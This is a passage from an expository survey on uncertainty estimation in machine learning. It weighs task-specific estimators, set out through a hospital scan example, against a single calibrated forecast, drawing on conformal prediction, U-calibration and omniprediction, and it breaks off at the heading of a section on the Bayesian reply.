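The evidential network's estimates are almost perfectly correlated, yet it comes closest to the best achievable choices. NatPN's estimates are negatively correlated, but its gap from the best achievable choices is more than four times as large. Ranking these methods by correlation alone would have reversed their order. The gap measures loss and regret relative to their values when the program answers everything, so it does not reflect how good a method's predictions are.

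CIFAR-10H is a poor test of the split's benefits, because true loss and true regret rank its images almost identically. Pig and Treeversity#6, two of the DCIC datasets, are better tests. For networks trained on the full spread of labels, the rank correlation between true loss and true regret was only 0.50 on Pig and 0.52 on Treeversity#6, so users who care about loss need a noticeably different ranking from users who care about regret.

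The methods did not provide them. The median gap across methods with both estimates was 0.40 on Pig and 0.28 on Treeversity#6. Adding the second estimate reduced this gap by only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6. The largest improvement on either dataset was 22%, for a kind of ensemble that takes less compute, on Treeversity#6. These figures overstate how well the two estimates work together, because the researchers chose the best weights using the test images, which a real user could not do.

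On a third dataset, QualityMRI, the second estimate reduced the gap by 25% to 52%. But the rankings of methods by regret were almost uncorrelated between two training runs on this dataset, so the improvement may not be reliable.

These results are stronger evidence against current estimates than against the split itself, since the true components would have a gap of zero by definition. They also cover only abstention. A pair of estimates that does not improve abstention might still help an engineer detect unfamiliar inputs, as the Mahalanobis score did. But anyone who wants to show that separate estimates are worth having now has a test to pass, and few datasets are suitable for it.

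### What the split is still good for

Most critics are willing to keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 ICLR blog post that argues much the same as Kirchhof and colleagues, recommends using them as a rough indication of what an estimate is for. It says authors should then state exactly what they mean and what they want to use the estimate for. It also suggests speaking of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties in the plural. By its count, a new preprint with one of the words in its title or abstract appeared almost every day in 2024.

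The distinction also bears on the question of whether to collect more information, which total uncertainty can't answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary settles only the question about the word. Kirchhof and colleagues agree that the distinction remains important in training, particularly for choosing which examples to label. A charity with a fixed budget faces the same question when it chooses between more labels and better cameras. It would still do better to estimate the benefit of each purchase directly, but the distinction is a reason to consider both.

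Recent methods for correcting probabilities give the split a more concrete use. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, start from the fact that an ensemble can be too confident about unfamiliar inputs and not confident enough about familiar ones. Ordinary temperature scaling of the averaged prediction can't fix this, because it makes every prediction more confident or every prediction less confident. JUCAL uses two constants:

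1. Divide each network's raw outputs, before the softmax, by a constant c₁. A value below 1 makes each network more confident.
2. Multiply each network's distance from the ensemble's average output by a constant c₂. A value above 1 makes the networks disagree more.
3. Turn the results into probabilities and average them.
4. Choose the two constants that give the lowest log loss on a validation set.

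Suppose an ensemble of two networks classifies a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar one as seal or penguin. Each network's raw output is the log odds of a seal. Both networks output 1 for the familiar photograph, but they output 3 and −1 for the unfamiliar one. The table shows the ensemble's probability of a seal.

| Constants | Familiar photograph | Unfamiliar photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
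| c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1 (no correction) | 73% | 61% |
| c₁ = 1, c₂ = 2 | 73% | 52% |
| c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 2 | 88% | 50% |

Doubling the disagreement changes the uncertainty estimate only for the unfamiliar photograph, because the networks agree completely about the familiar one. Applying both constants lowers the ensemble's uncertainty for the familiar photograph and raises it for the unfamiliar one.

Heiss and colleagues tested the method on text classification with ensembles of fine-tuned language models. Compared with the best existing corrections, it reduced log loss by up to 15% and made prediction sets up to 20% smaller at the same coverage. In some cases, a corrected ensemble of five models did better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of as many as fifty. These are the best cases from a version the researchers call preliminary. Azizi and colleagues' earlier method, CLEAR, used two constants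 in the same way for regression.

The gains show that disagreement between the networks contains information that the averaged prediction loses, but not that JUCAL has separated noise from ignorance. Dividing the outputs by c₁ also changes how much the networks disagree, so the two constants don't control two separate quantities. JUCAL doesn't need that separation, because it chooses both constants by how well they improve a single predictive distribution.

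## Building an estimator for a stated task

Anyone who knows what an uncertainty estimate is for can skip the argument over what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. The clearest statement of this view is Kirchhof's 2024 proposal to write the task as a loss and train an estimator to predict that loss. He reasons that an uncertainty estimate should predict how wrong a model will be, and that the loss function defines what "wrong" means for the task. Outlier detection, for example, becomes a two-class problem, familiar or unfamiliar, under zero-one loss. Further tasks "do not have to be fitted into the epistemic-aleatoric dichotomy".

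The loss alone still leaves a lot open. Two hospitals can both detect outliers under zero-one loss and need different scores, because their outliers differ. Mucsányi and colleagues ask for a precise definition of the task for each estimator. Six choices can each change which score is best, so a usable definition has to settle all of them:

1. The action that a high score will trigger.
2. The cost of each mistake, including the cost of acting needlessly.
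3. The population of inputs, and whether the decision concerns one input or a whole batch.
4. The reference for truth, by which someone will later call the score right or wrong.
5. The metric that adds up the successes and failures.
6. The data available for tuning.

### One classifier, three specifications

Suppose a hospital has a program that labels chest scans as showing a tumor or not. The hospital also wants the program to refer doubtful scans to a doctor, raise an alarm when a scanner develops a fault, and pick old scans for radiologists to annotate. The specification for an uncertainty estimator would have no line that is the same for all three tasks.

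| | Referral | Faulty scanner | Annotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | A doctor reads this scan | An engineer inspects the machine | Radiologists label this scan |
| Mistakes | Missed tumors, false reports, wasted readings | Days of bad scans, needless stoppages | Fees for labels that teach the program little |
| Population | Next month's patients | A day's scans from one machine | The archive to choose from, and future patients |
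| Reference | Biopsy or later follow-up | The engineer's findings | Results of the retrained program |
| Metric | Average cost per scan received | Days until the alarm, at one false alarm a year | Accuracy gained per label |
| Tuning data | Recent scans with known outcomes | Scans from working and broken machines | Labeled scans for replaying the choice |

Suppose a program can refer a scan to a doctor, with a loss of 1 for the doctor's reading, 100 for a missed tumor and 5 for a false report of a tumor. If t is the probability of a tumor, clearing the patient has an expected loss of 100t and reporting a tumor has an expected loss of 5(1 − t). Referral has a loss of 1, assuming the doctor is always right, so it is the best option when t is between 1% and 80%. The program should therefore refer a scan with a 2% chance of a tumor, but report a tumor without referral when the chance is 85%.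 Entropy is 0.098 nats for the first scan and 0.423 for the second, so ranking scans by entropy would put the second ahead of the first for referral.

The metric used to evaluate an estimator also matters. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the error rate among answered inputs suits a single threshold but not the usual average over many thresholds, and proposes a generalized risk that counts errors as a share of all inputs. Suppose one program answers 100 of 1,000 scans with 5 errors, and another answers 900 with 27 errors. The first has a higher error rate among answered scans (5% against 3%) but a lower generalized risk (0.5% against 2.7%), because it makes fewer errors in total.

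The engineer can judge the average score over many scans instead of each scan alone. Suppose a worn part raises the average score by 0.3 standard deviations, and the scores follow a bell curve. The AUROC is then 0.58 on single scans, barely better than chance. The average over 100 independent scans varies only a tenth as much, and its AUROC is 0.98. A score that looks useless on a standard benchmark of single images could therefore be good enough for this job.

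In annotation, the hospital can't check a score against a correct answer for each scan, because the value of a label depends on what the program learns from it. It can still compare scores using scans that already have labels. It hides the labels, uses each score to choose 500 scans, retrains the program on each set with its labels, and compares the results with those from 500 scans chosen at random.

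### Matching the measure to the loss

The easiest method is to compute the score from probabilities the program already produces, which requires no new model and no examples of failure. For referral, the matching score is the smaller of 100t and 5(1 − t). The theoretical argument for this score is the same as the one for matched losses in selective prediction.

It does need accurate probabilities around the thresholds, and these can be hard to check. Among 1,000 scans with a true tumor risk of 1%, the hospital would expect 10 tumors, give or take about 6. It could therefore hardly tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.7%, and the decision to refer depends on such differences.

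For annotation, the estimator should measure how much labeling a scan is expected to reduce loss on future patients, which requires a second-order distribution and a sample of future scans. This approach doesn't work for the scanner, because the engineer's loss doesn't depend on the diagnosis and so no function of the tumor probability is guaranteed to reflect that loss.

### Predicting the model's own mistakes

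A second route is to learn the loss from examples. *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (2019) attached a small module to a network for this purpose and used the predicted losses to choose which examples to label. In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

1. Run labeled examples through the trained classifier, and record its internal features and its loss on each one.
2. Train a small network to predict the loss from the features.
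3. Report the predicted loss with every new answer.

The first step should use examples the classifier didn't train on. A network can fit its training set almost perfectly, and a module trained only on those small losses will predict small losses everywhere.

Training the classifier and the module together causes another problem. Kirchhof found that their objectives conflict in the shared layers and that both perform worse as a result. He therefore stopped the module's training signal from reaching those layers. This kept the features fixed, so he could compute them once and store them. Training the module for a large image model on 92 million samples then took 2 hours and 26 minutes on one graphics processor, instead of 18 days.

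In classification, the extra output can instead predict correctness, the probability that the top class is right. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) builds such a predictor for CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the candidate classes. The predictor receives the features of the picture, the features of the name CLIP chose, and a weighted mix of the features of all the candidate names. It can therefore take into account that the list contains another class easily confused with "Siberian husky".

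The table shows the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%, so lower is better. The middle column is an average over 13 datasets that the predictors had trained on with labels. For the last column, the predictors trained on a large collection of captioned web images and were then tested on 12 datasets they had not seen.

| Score | Trained on the same dataset | Trained elsewhere |
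| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP's highest class probability (no training) | 70.6% | 70.5% |
| Loss predictor that sees only the picture | 57.4% | 89.1% |
| ViLU | 29.9% | 68.6% |

A predictor trained for one task on one kind of data beat the general score by 40.7 percentage points. On 12 new datasets, the lead shrank to 1.9 points, and ViLU did worse than the general score on 4 of them. The picture-only loss predictor did far worse than no training. Most of what these predictors learned was evidently specific to their training data.

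The choice of target also mattered. On ImageNet, a version of ViLU that predicted the loss had a false-positive rate of 63.2%, compared with 47.4% for the version that predicted correctness. Lafon and colleagues report that ViLU needs 2.5% of ImageNet's training data, or about 30,000 labeled pictures, to outperform the general score. Few hospitals have that many scans with confirmed outcomes, though ViLU needed less data on the smaller datasets.

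*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for problems with two classes, a learned loss predictor can improve on the expected loss implied by the classifier's own probabilities only if those probabilities are miscalibrated for some group of inputs that the predictor can recognize. If the tumor program is overconfident about patients with scarred lungs, a loss predictor can learn to raise its estimate for them. But the hospital could use the same discovery to correct the tumor probabilities, which would improve the diagnoses too.

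The case for a separate predictor is therefore strongest when it has information the classifier lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model built elsewhere and also has the patients' histories and the doctors' notes. The hospital may be unable to retrain the model, but it can use those records to train a small predictor of the model's errors.

A more detailed prediction requires more detailed labels. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) predicts whether an answer is right and, if wrong, whether the cause is an ordinary mistake, a corrupted image or a deliberate attack. It trains a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the model's features as a few active concepts out of 49,152, and then classifies the outcome from the 300 most active concepts. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones on CIFAR-10 was 0.939, against 0.917 for the best of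 the other failure predictors tested. The paper does not compare it with plain confidence.

They also had to create most of the failures, using four kinds of corruption and two kinds of attack, and they built the test set in a similar way. The hospital could simulate scanner faults like this, but it would learn little about faults that nobody had thought to simulate.

### Subtracting the noise

A predicted loss is high both for a scan that every doctor finds ambiguous and for one that only the program misreads. If the hospital can send scans to a better reader, it wants to know the difference. Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, which Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, introduced, estimates it by subtraction:

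1. Compute the trained model's loss on held-out labeled examples.
2. Train a second model e(x) to predict that loss.
3. Estimate the noise a(x), the loss that even the best possible predictor would incur.
4. Use e(x) − a(x) as the score.

This estimate of regret doesn't depend on disagreement between models, so it can detect the error of the straight lines fitted to the curve x², which agree almost perfectly but are all too low at x = 1. An accurate error predictor would predict a squared error of 0.454 there, and subtracting the noise of 0.01 leaves the true regret of 0.444.

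The third step is the hard one. Lahlou and colleagues describe three cases. In many simulations, the noise is known to be zero. In other settings, one can repeat the measurement and see how much the outcomes vary. When neither applies, they set a(x) to zero and accept an estimate that is too high. The overestimate does no harm to a ranking if the noise is about the same everywhere, but with a(x) set to zero, the method is just loss prediction.

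The hospital could use the second option by having two doctors read each scan independently. If p(c) is the share of doctors who would choose label c, two of them disagree with probability 1 − Σ p(c)², which is the noise under Brier loss. A model trained to predict disagreement between pairs of readers therefore estimates a(x). But the regret estimate is the predicted loss minus the predicted noise, so errors in either one affect it. If the predicted loss is 0.30 and the predicted noise is 0.25, and each may be off by 0.05, the regret could be anything from zero to 0.15. This method also counts mistakes that the readers share as correct labels.

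Lahlou and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. To get examples of failure without using outside images, they held out some of the CIFAR-10 classes during training and treated those as unfamiliar. The second model's inputs were an estimate of how common each image was and a measure of the classifier's variance. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual losses on the house numbers, compared with 0.381 for a deep ensemble. However, it was no better than the ensemble at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, as both had an AUROC of 0.933.

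Because the noise term was zero, this experiment tested the error predictor but not the subtraction. The procedure takes about as much compute to train as an ensemble of five networks. It also may not pick good scans for the hospital to annotate, since even choosing scans by their true regret often did worse than choosing at random.

### Combining two scores

Sometimes there are two reasons to take the same action. For example, the hospital should refer a scan if the program is likely to misread it or if a fault has ruined it. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) treats deciding when to refer for either reason as a separate task from ordinary OOD detection. The best score for this task is the expected loss plus a weighted density ratio, as with the charity's stray photographs.

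Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the weight for any set of costs. Let ε₁ be the cost of referring a normal scan, ε₂ that of answering a ruined one and ε₃ that of referring a ruined one. If r(x) is the expected cost of the program's answer on a normal scan, g(x) the density ratio of ruined to normal scans, and π the share of ruined scans, the program should refer when

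r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > ε₁

Suppose ε₁ and ε₃ are 1, ε₂ is 21, and one scan in 1,000 is ruined. The weight on g is then about 0.02. If the program clears a patient whose scan shows a tumor risk of 0.3%, the expected loss is 0.3, so the program should refer the scan when g exceeds 35. At a tumor risk of 0.9%, it should refer the scan when g exceeds 5. If one scan in 100 is ruined, these thresholds fall to about 3.5 and 0.5, so the hospital needs a rough idea of how often scans are ruined.

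The hospital may not know the costs or the failure rate. Franc and colleagues show that it can instead minimize errors on the normal scans the program answers, while requiring the program to answer at least a certain share of normal scans and at most a certain share of ruined ones. The best score is again r plus a multiple of g. The hospital can choose the multiple on validation data, which must include ruined scans. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a similar rule from a joint cost of wrong answers, needless rejections and unfamiliar inputs that are not rejected, then puts estimates of the two quantities into that rule.

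In an artificial problem where Franc and colleagues knew the expected loss and the density ratio exactly, the program had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. With the density ratio alone, the error rate on the accepted familiar inputs was 15.7%. With the best combination of the two, it was 13.3%. Expected loss alone could not meet both requirements.

The gains on real images were much smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, ordinary confidence gave an error rate of 0.676% when the program accepted 80% of familiar images. Adding a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples lowered the rate to 0.652%, a difference of about two errors on a test set of 10,000 familiar images. But the combination matched the better of the two scores on each of the usual measures, which neither score did alone.

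A simpler design gives each score its own threshold, and the program answers only if the scan passes both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. Its advantage is that the scores don't need a common scale. A distance between features, for example, is not a density ratio, and adding it to an expected cost makes sense only after tuning. The drawback is that the rule ignores the combined effect of two moderate warnings. In the hospital example, a scan with r = 0.9 and g = 20 passes separate limits of 1 and 35, although its combined score is 1.3 and the program should refer it.

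Li, Sha and colleagues found that using two scores instead of one made classifiers substantially more reliable when unfamiliar images were clearly different from the training data, but only marginally more reliable when the images were similar to it. One of their measures takes the best result over all pairs of thresholds. Those pairs include the single-score case, where the other score's threshold accepts every image. By this measure, two scores can therefore never do worse than one, and part of any gain comes automatically from having a second threshold to adjust.

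### What specialization costs

The hospital could write three specifications because it knew its three uses, but a company that publishes a model for others to build on doesn't know what they will use it for. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024), which adds ready-made loss predictors to large image models, acknowledges that nobody can calibrate a score for an unknown task. Kirchhof expects users to start with a general estimate of this kind and then fine-tune it on their own loss.

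The general estimate is useful even before that. Kirchhof tested it on image search, with databases the model had not trained on. Refusing unclear queries lowered the error by 14%, and removing unclear pictures from the database lowered it by 17%. The estimate can't replace a detector for pictures from new datasets, though, because its scores on them followed the same distribution as on the training data.

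Several estimators also take more work to maintain than one. Computing is often the smaller part of that work, since three scores can share one network's features and a small module trains in hours. But every time the hospital retrains its program on newly annotated scans, the features change, so it has to retrain the error predictor, refit the scanner alarm and reset the thresholds, with someone responsible for each. Avoiding two errors in 8,000 answers may not justify that work, while ViLU's gain on familiar datasets probably would.

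Labels for the task may be missing because of the task itself. If doctors read only the scans that the program refers, nobody finds out about its errors on the rest, and those are the errors the referral score is supposed to prevent. The hospital can also send doctors a random sample of the scans the program answers itself, but this is slow. If the program answers 10,000 scans a month with an error rate of 1%, checking 2% of them reveals about two errors a month, and collecting 100 errors to train on would take about four years. Until then, a score computed from the program's own probabilities may be the only realistic choice.

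The most serious objection is that a score tuned to one benchmark can fail on the next, as the Mahalanobis detector lost its lead once the corruptions grew more severe. A random split of the tuning data can't reveal this, because both halves contain the same kinds of failure. The hospital should instead hold out all the data from one kind of fault, or from one scanner, tune the score on the rest, and test both the score and ordinary confidence on the held-out data. If the specialized score does better only on the faults it was tuned for, ordinary confidence is the safer choice for new ones.

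## The case for one forecast that serves every user

A weather service publishes a 30% chance of rain without asking what its users need, and farmers, builders and market traders decide for themselves what to do about it. The best argument against building a separate estimator for each task is that a machine-learning model could serve its users in the same way. The argument applies to a full predictive distribution, not a single uncertainty score, and it is a theorem for a large class of users.

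### Why the true probabilities are enough

The same rain forecast can serve users with different protection costs, and the forecaster doesn't need to know those costs. Suppose rain would do a user damage of 1, and protection costs c and prevents all of it. If the chance of rain is t, she expects to lose t without protection and c with it, so she should protect whenever t is above c. At a 30% chance of rain, a farmer whose protection costs 20% of the possible damage should protect, and a builder whose protection costs 50% should not. If the forecast is calibrated, then over 100 days with this forecast the farmer loses 20 instead of 30 by protecting, and the builder loses 30 instead of 50 by not protecting.

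An uncertainty score computed from the forecast would not have been enough for the builder to decide whether to protect. Chances of 30% and 70% have the same entropy, 0.611 nats, but the builder should protect only at 70%.

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) proves the general result for any number of outcomes and actions. A user who cares only about her average utility can choose the best action separately for each observation. The expected utility of action a after observation o is Σ p(s|o) u(s, a), summed over the possible outcomes s. This sum depends on the observation only through the probabilities p(s|o), so the same action is best for any two observations with the same probabilities. She can therefore keep only the probabilities and discard the observation without lowering her average utility. Abstaining with a fixed penalty can be one of the actions,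 so the result also covers Chow's rule.

### Users who want a guarantee

Some users care less about their average result than about avoiding a bad day. Suppose a forecast gives a 70% chance of dry weather, 27% of ordinary rain and 3% of a storm. A market trader can open her stall with a rented awning, open it without one, or stay at home. A storm would wreck the awning. The table shows her profit in dollars.

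| Action | Dry | Rain | Storm | Average | Profit with at least 95% probability | Average over the worst 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open without awning | 100 | 0 | −100 | 67 | 0 | −60 |
| Open with awning | 60 | 50 | −200 | 49.5 | 50 | −100 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trader who wants the highest average profit opens without the awning, while one who wants the highest profit she can count on with 95% probability rents it. The second goal is called value at risk, and Simeone shows that a user who pursues it needs only a prediction set, a list of outcomes that contains the true one with at least the required probability. Here the set {dry, rain} has a probability of 97%. The trader finds each action's worst profit within the set and picks the action for which it is highest. She again rents the awning, with a worst profit of 50 dollars.

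A suitable set always exists. The action with the best guarantee earns at least the guaranteed amount with a probability of at least 95%, so the outcomes in which it does so form a valid set. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) concludes that prediction sets are the right way to communicate uncertainty to such risk-averse users, as calibrated forecasts are for users who maximize an average.

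Even so, the forecast contains the knowledge that risk-averse users need. The trader's 95% figures and her set come from the same three probabilities, but the set leaves out information that other users need. As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, a prediction set doesn't indicate which of its members are more credible, so a trader who received only {dry, rain} could not work out which action does best on average. A trader who wants to limit her average loss in the worst 5% of cases could not choose an action either, because the set leaves out the storm. With the full forecast, she would see that she should stay at home.

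The best set also depends on the user. Suppose the forecast is 84% calm, 8% gale and 8% frost, and two users each want a 90% guarantee. Each can leave one of the two hazards out of the set, and gains most by leaving out the one that would do them more harm. The trader with an awning leaves out the gale, and a fruit grower leaves out the frost. Kiyani and colleagues therefore design their sets for a stated utility.

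Sets do have an advantage when the probabilities are only estimates. Conformal prediction reaches its chosen coverage even if the model's probabilities are wrong, because it uses held-out examples to adjust the sets. Kiyani and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about the user's utility that works with any predictive model, but holds only on average over inputs.

### What calibration gives a decision-maker

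No program has the true probabilities, so the theorem matters in practice only if part of its guarantee still holds when the forecast is imperfect. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that perfect calibration gives every user, whatever her loss function. "No surprises" means that acting on the forecast leads to the average loss that the forecast implied. "No regrets" means that no other rule based on the forecast alone would have done better. For example, the farmer can't gain by treating every 30% as if it were 15%.

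Both guarantees apply to averages, so the days with a 30% forecast may include some with a true chance of 5% and others with 55%. The farmer would act differently on these two kinds of days if she could tell them apart.

The calibration decision loss measures how much users can lose by trusting forecasts that aren't perfectly calibrated. It is the most that any user with a bounded loss could save by correcting the forecasts before acting on them. If a service states 10% on days when it rains 30% of the time, the farmer leaves her crop unprotected and loses 0.3 a day, when she could have lost 0.2. The builder loses nothing extra, because he wouldn't protect at 30% either.

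This quantity is easy to define but, in general, impossible to measure. Suppose a service publishes forecasts with so many decimal places that none ever repeats. The last digits might indicate whether it will rain or might mean nothing, and a sample in which each forecast appears once is consistent with both. Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite sample size is always enough, even if the correction is required to change no faster than the forecast.

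Measurement becomes possible if the correction must preserve the order of the forecasts, so that a higher forecast never ends up below a lower one. An old algorithm called pool adjacent violators then finds one correction that does about as well as the best order-preserving correction for every proper loss. It sorts past days by their forecasts, starts with each day's outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) as its own group, and merges neighboring groups whenever the one with lower forecasts has the higher average outcome. Each group's average becomes its corrected forecast, so outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 give corrected forecasts of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. The service can therefore correct its forecasts once for all its users, at least for errors that an order-preserving correction can fix.

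### Low regret for a user nobody has met

A forecaster who does well on one score can still serve some users badly, as *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster always states either 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. The average squared error is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 from stating 50% every day. But consider a user whose protection costs 10% of the damage rain would otherwise do. With the constant forecast, she protects every day and loses 0.10 of that damage a day. With the overconfident forecasts, she protects on half of the days, at an average cost of 0.05, and is unprotected in the rain on a tenth of all days, so she loses 0.15 a day, or 50% more. *U-Calibration* proves that every bounded proper scoring rule has this weakness, because forecasts that are good by one rule can be bad by another.

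The U-calibration error is the forecaster's largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss from forecasting the overall frequency of rain every day. If the U-calibration error is small relative to the number of days, no user with bounded losses does much worse by following the forecasts than by knowing that frequency.

To cover every possible user when there are two outcomes, it is enough to check users like the farmer and the builder, who each have two actions and one threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, with losses on a common scale, the largest regret among these users is at least half the largest regret among all users.

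Ordinary calibration is sufficient for low regret, since no user's regret can exceed four times the total calibration error, but it isn't necessary. A forecaster who says 50% every day has zero calibration error if it rains on half the days. Nudging each forecast by a different tiny amount, up on rainy days and down on dry ones, brings every forecast closer to the truth and leaves no user worse off. But each value then appears only once, next to an outcome of 0 or 1, so the measured calibration error rises to almost 0.5 a day.

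U-calibration is a weaker requirement than calibration, and it is also easier to achieve. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method whose U-calibration error over T days grows only as √T, however the weather behaves. That is the best possible rate even for a single user whose losses the forecaster knows. Calibration error must grow faster. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) puts the current lower bound at T to the power 0.54389, and the best known method is only slightly better than T to the power 2/3. After 10,000 days, ignoring constant factors, the error would be 100 for U-calibration and between 150 and 464 for calibration.

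When the number of outcomes K is more than two, regret grows as K√T, under a slightly weaker guarantee. Forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still leave some users with high regret. With four or more outcomes, no simple family of threshold users can represent all the others.

### From the base rate to better rivals

U-calibration compares the forecaster with a very weak baseline. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a city. A service that forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day has zero regret. It is also perfectly calibrated, as Simeone notes of any forecast that ignores the input and repeats the overall frequencies. Another calibrated service forecasts 0% on half of the days and 60% on the rest.

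| User | Daily loss with 30% every day | Daily loss with 0% or 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farmer (protection costs 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Builder (protection costs 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both services satisfy the calibration guarantees, but the second is better for both users. Omniprediction sets a higher standard by comparing the forecast with rules that use the input. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, start from a family of losses and a class of rival rules, such as all linear rules. A predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in the family,

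expected loss of acting on the forecast ≤ expected loss of the best rival for ℓ + ε

"Acting on the forecast" means taking the action that would be best if the forecast were true. This step needs no further data, so a user can choose her loss long after training. Gopalan and colleagues have medical decisions in mind, where a new treatment may bring risks and benefits that nobody foresaw during training.

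The standard is demanding because each loss can have a different best rival. In an example adapted from theirs, two instruments give readings u and v, and the true chance of rain is u/(u + v). The farmer should protect when u is above v/4, and the builder when u is above v. Both rules are linear, but the farmer's yes-or-no answers can't be converted into the builder's, while both sets of answers can be worked out from the forecast u/(u + v). Numerical outcomes raise the same problem. If an outcome is 0 with probability 40% and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, the best guess is 0.54 under squared error and 0.83 under absolute error, and neither guess determines the other.

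The true probabilities are an omnipredictor for any losses and any rivals. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) begins by asking why, in order to find out how much of the truth a forecast must get right. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, set out the answer as two conditions:

1. For every loss, the forecast's own probabilities correctly predict the average loss from acting on the forecast.
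2. For every loss and every rival, those probabilities also correctly predict the rival's average loss.

If we calculate average losses from the forecast's own probabilities, no rival strategy can beat acting on the forecast. Suppose those probabilities imply an average loss of 0.20 for the user and 0.20 for the best rival, and each figure is within 0.01 of the truth. Then the user loses at most 0.21 on average and the rival at least 0.19, so the rival's advantage is at most 0.02. The forecast can be wrong about many individual inputs as long as it is right about these average losses.

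### What omniprediction costs

The 2021 construction covers convex losses that don't change too abruptly, and it relies on multicalibration, or calibration within many overlapping groups of inputs as well as overall. Okoroafor and colleagues cover all losses of bounded variation, a much larger family that includes every bounded proper loss, and need less data. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) achieves the same rate with a predictor that always gives the same forecast for the same input. The earlier predictor was partly random, so two identical patients could have received different forecasts.

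Some routes to omniprediction require more examples than omniprediction itself. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) proves this for calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines overall calibration with errors unrelated to any rival's predictions. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of examples it requires, which holds even for randomized predictors. The table shows how many examples each goal requires, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors and the complexity of the rivals.

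| Goal | Growth in examples | With ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low loss for one known user | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Omniprediction, best current methods | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | at least 1/ε^2.5 | 100,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |
| Omniprediction, an earlier method | 1/ε^10 | 10^20 |

Serving every user now takes hardly more data than serving one, which seriously challenges the view that each loss needs its own model. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to subgroups. In its example, an intensive-care doctor needs quick yes-or-no judgments, an actuary needs accurate percentages, and each cares about different patients. One predictor can serve both about as well as the best competing predictor chosen for each loss and group. However, the allowance for error grows as groups shrink, and is ten times as large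 for a group that makes up 1% of patients as for the whole population.

All of these guarantees are relative to the rivals, which someone has to list before training, along with the losses and groups. If the rivals are weak, an omnipredictor can be poor too. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can even get the average outcome wrong. Suppose it rains on half of all days, in a pattern that none of the rivals can detect, so the best they can do is act as if the chance were always 50%. A forecaster that states 50% on every dry day and 100% on every rainy day is at least as useful to every user as the rivals are, which makes it an omnipredictor. But its forecasts average 75%, so someone who added them up to plan a season's irrigation would expect 75 rainy days in 100 and get 50.

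Casacuberta and colleagues also show how to rule this out, by requiring the forecast to correctly predict how much better each user will do by acting on it than by following a rival. Under mild conditions, a forecast that meets this requirement must satisfy a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. That form can be weaker than the one in the table, so it does not necessarily require more data.

### What a forecast of the label leaves out

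The sufficiency theorem applies only to users whose loss depends on just their action and the label, so it doesn't cover an engineer looking for photographs from outside the charity's archive. Such a photograph can have the same true probabilities as one from the archive, say 50% penguin and 50% seal, and no calculation from those probabilities can tell the two apart. Omniprediction doesn't help either, because its guarantee is an average over inputs from the same source as the training data.

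The theorem assumes that the program already has the true probabilities, in which case another label wouldn't improve it and the labeler would have nothing to do. When the program is imperfect, she needs to know whether the models behind the forecast disagree, which their average doesn't show.

The forecast also doesn't show how much data it is based on, which matters to a user who wants protection against errors in the forecast itself. Simeone gives a formula for how far the true probabilities could plausibly be from the observed frequencies. If it rained on 30% of 100 similar days, the formula gives an upper limit of about 45% for the true chance of rain, with 95% confidence. If it rained on 30% of only 20 days, the upper limit is 63%. A builder who wants to minimize the worst-case expected loss would take the risk with 100 days of data but protect against rain with 20, even though the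 forecast is 30% in both cases.

### The Bayesian reply

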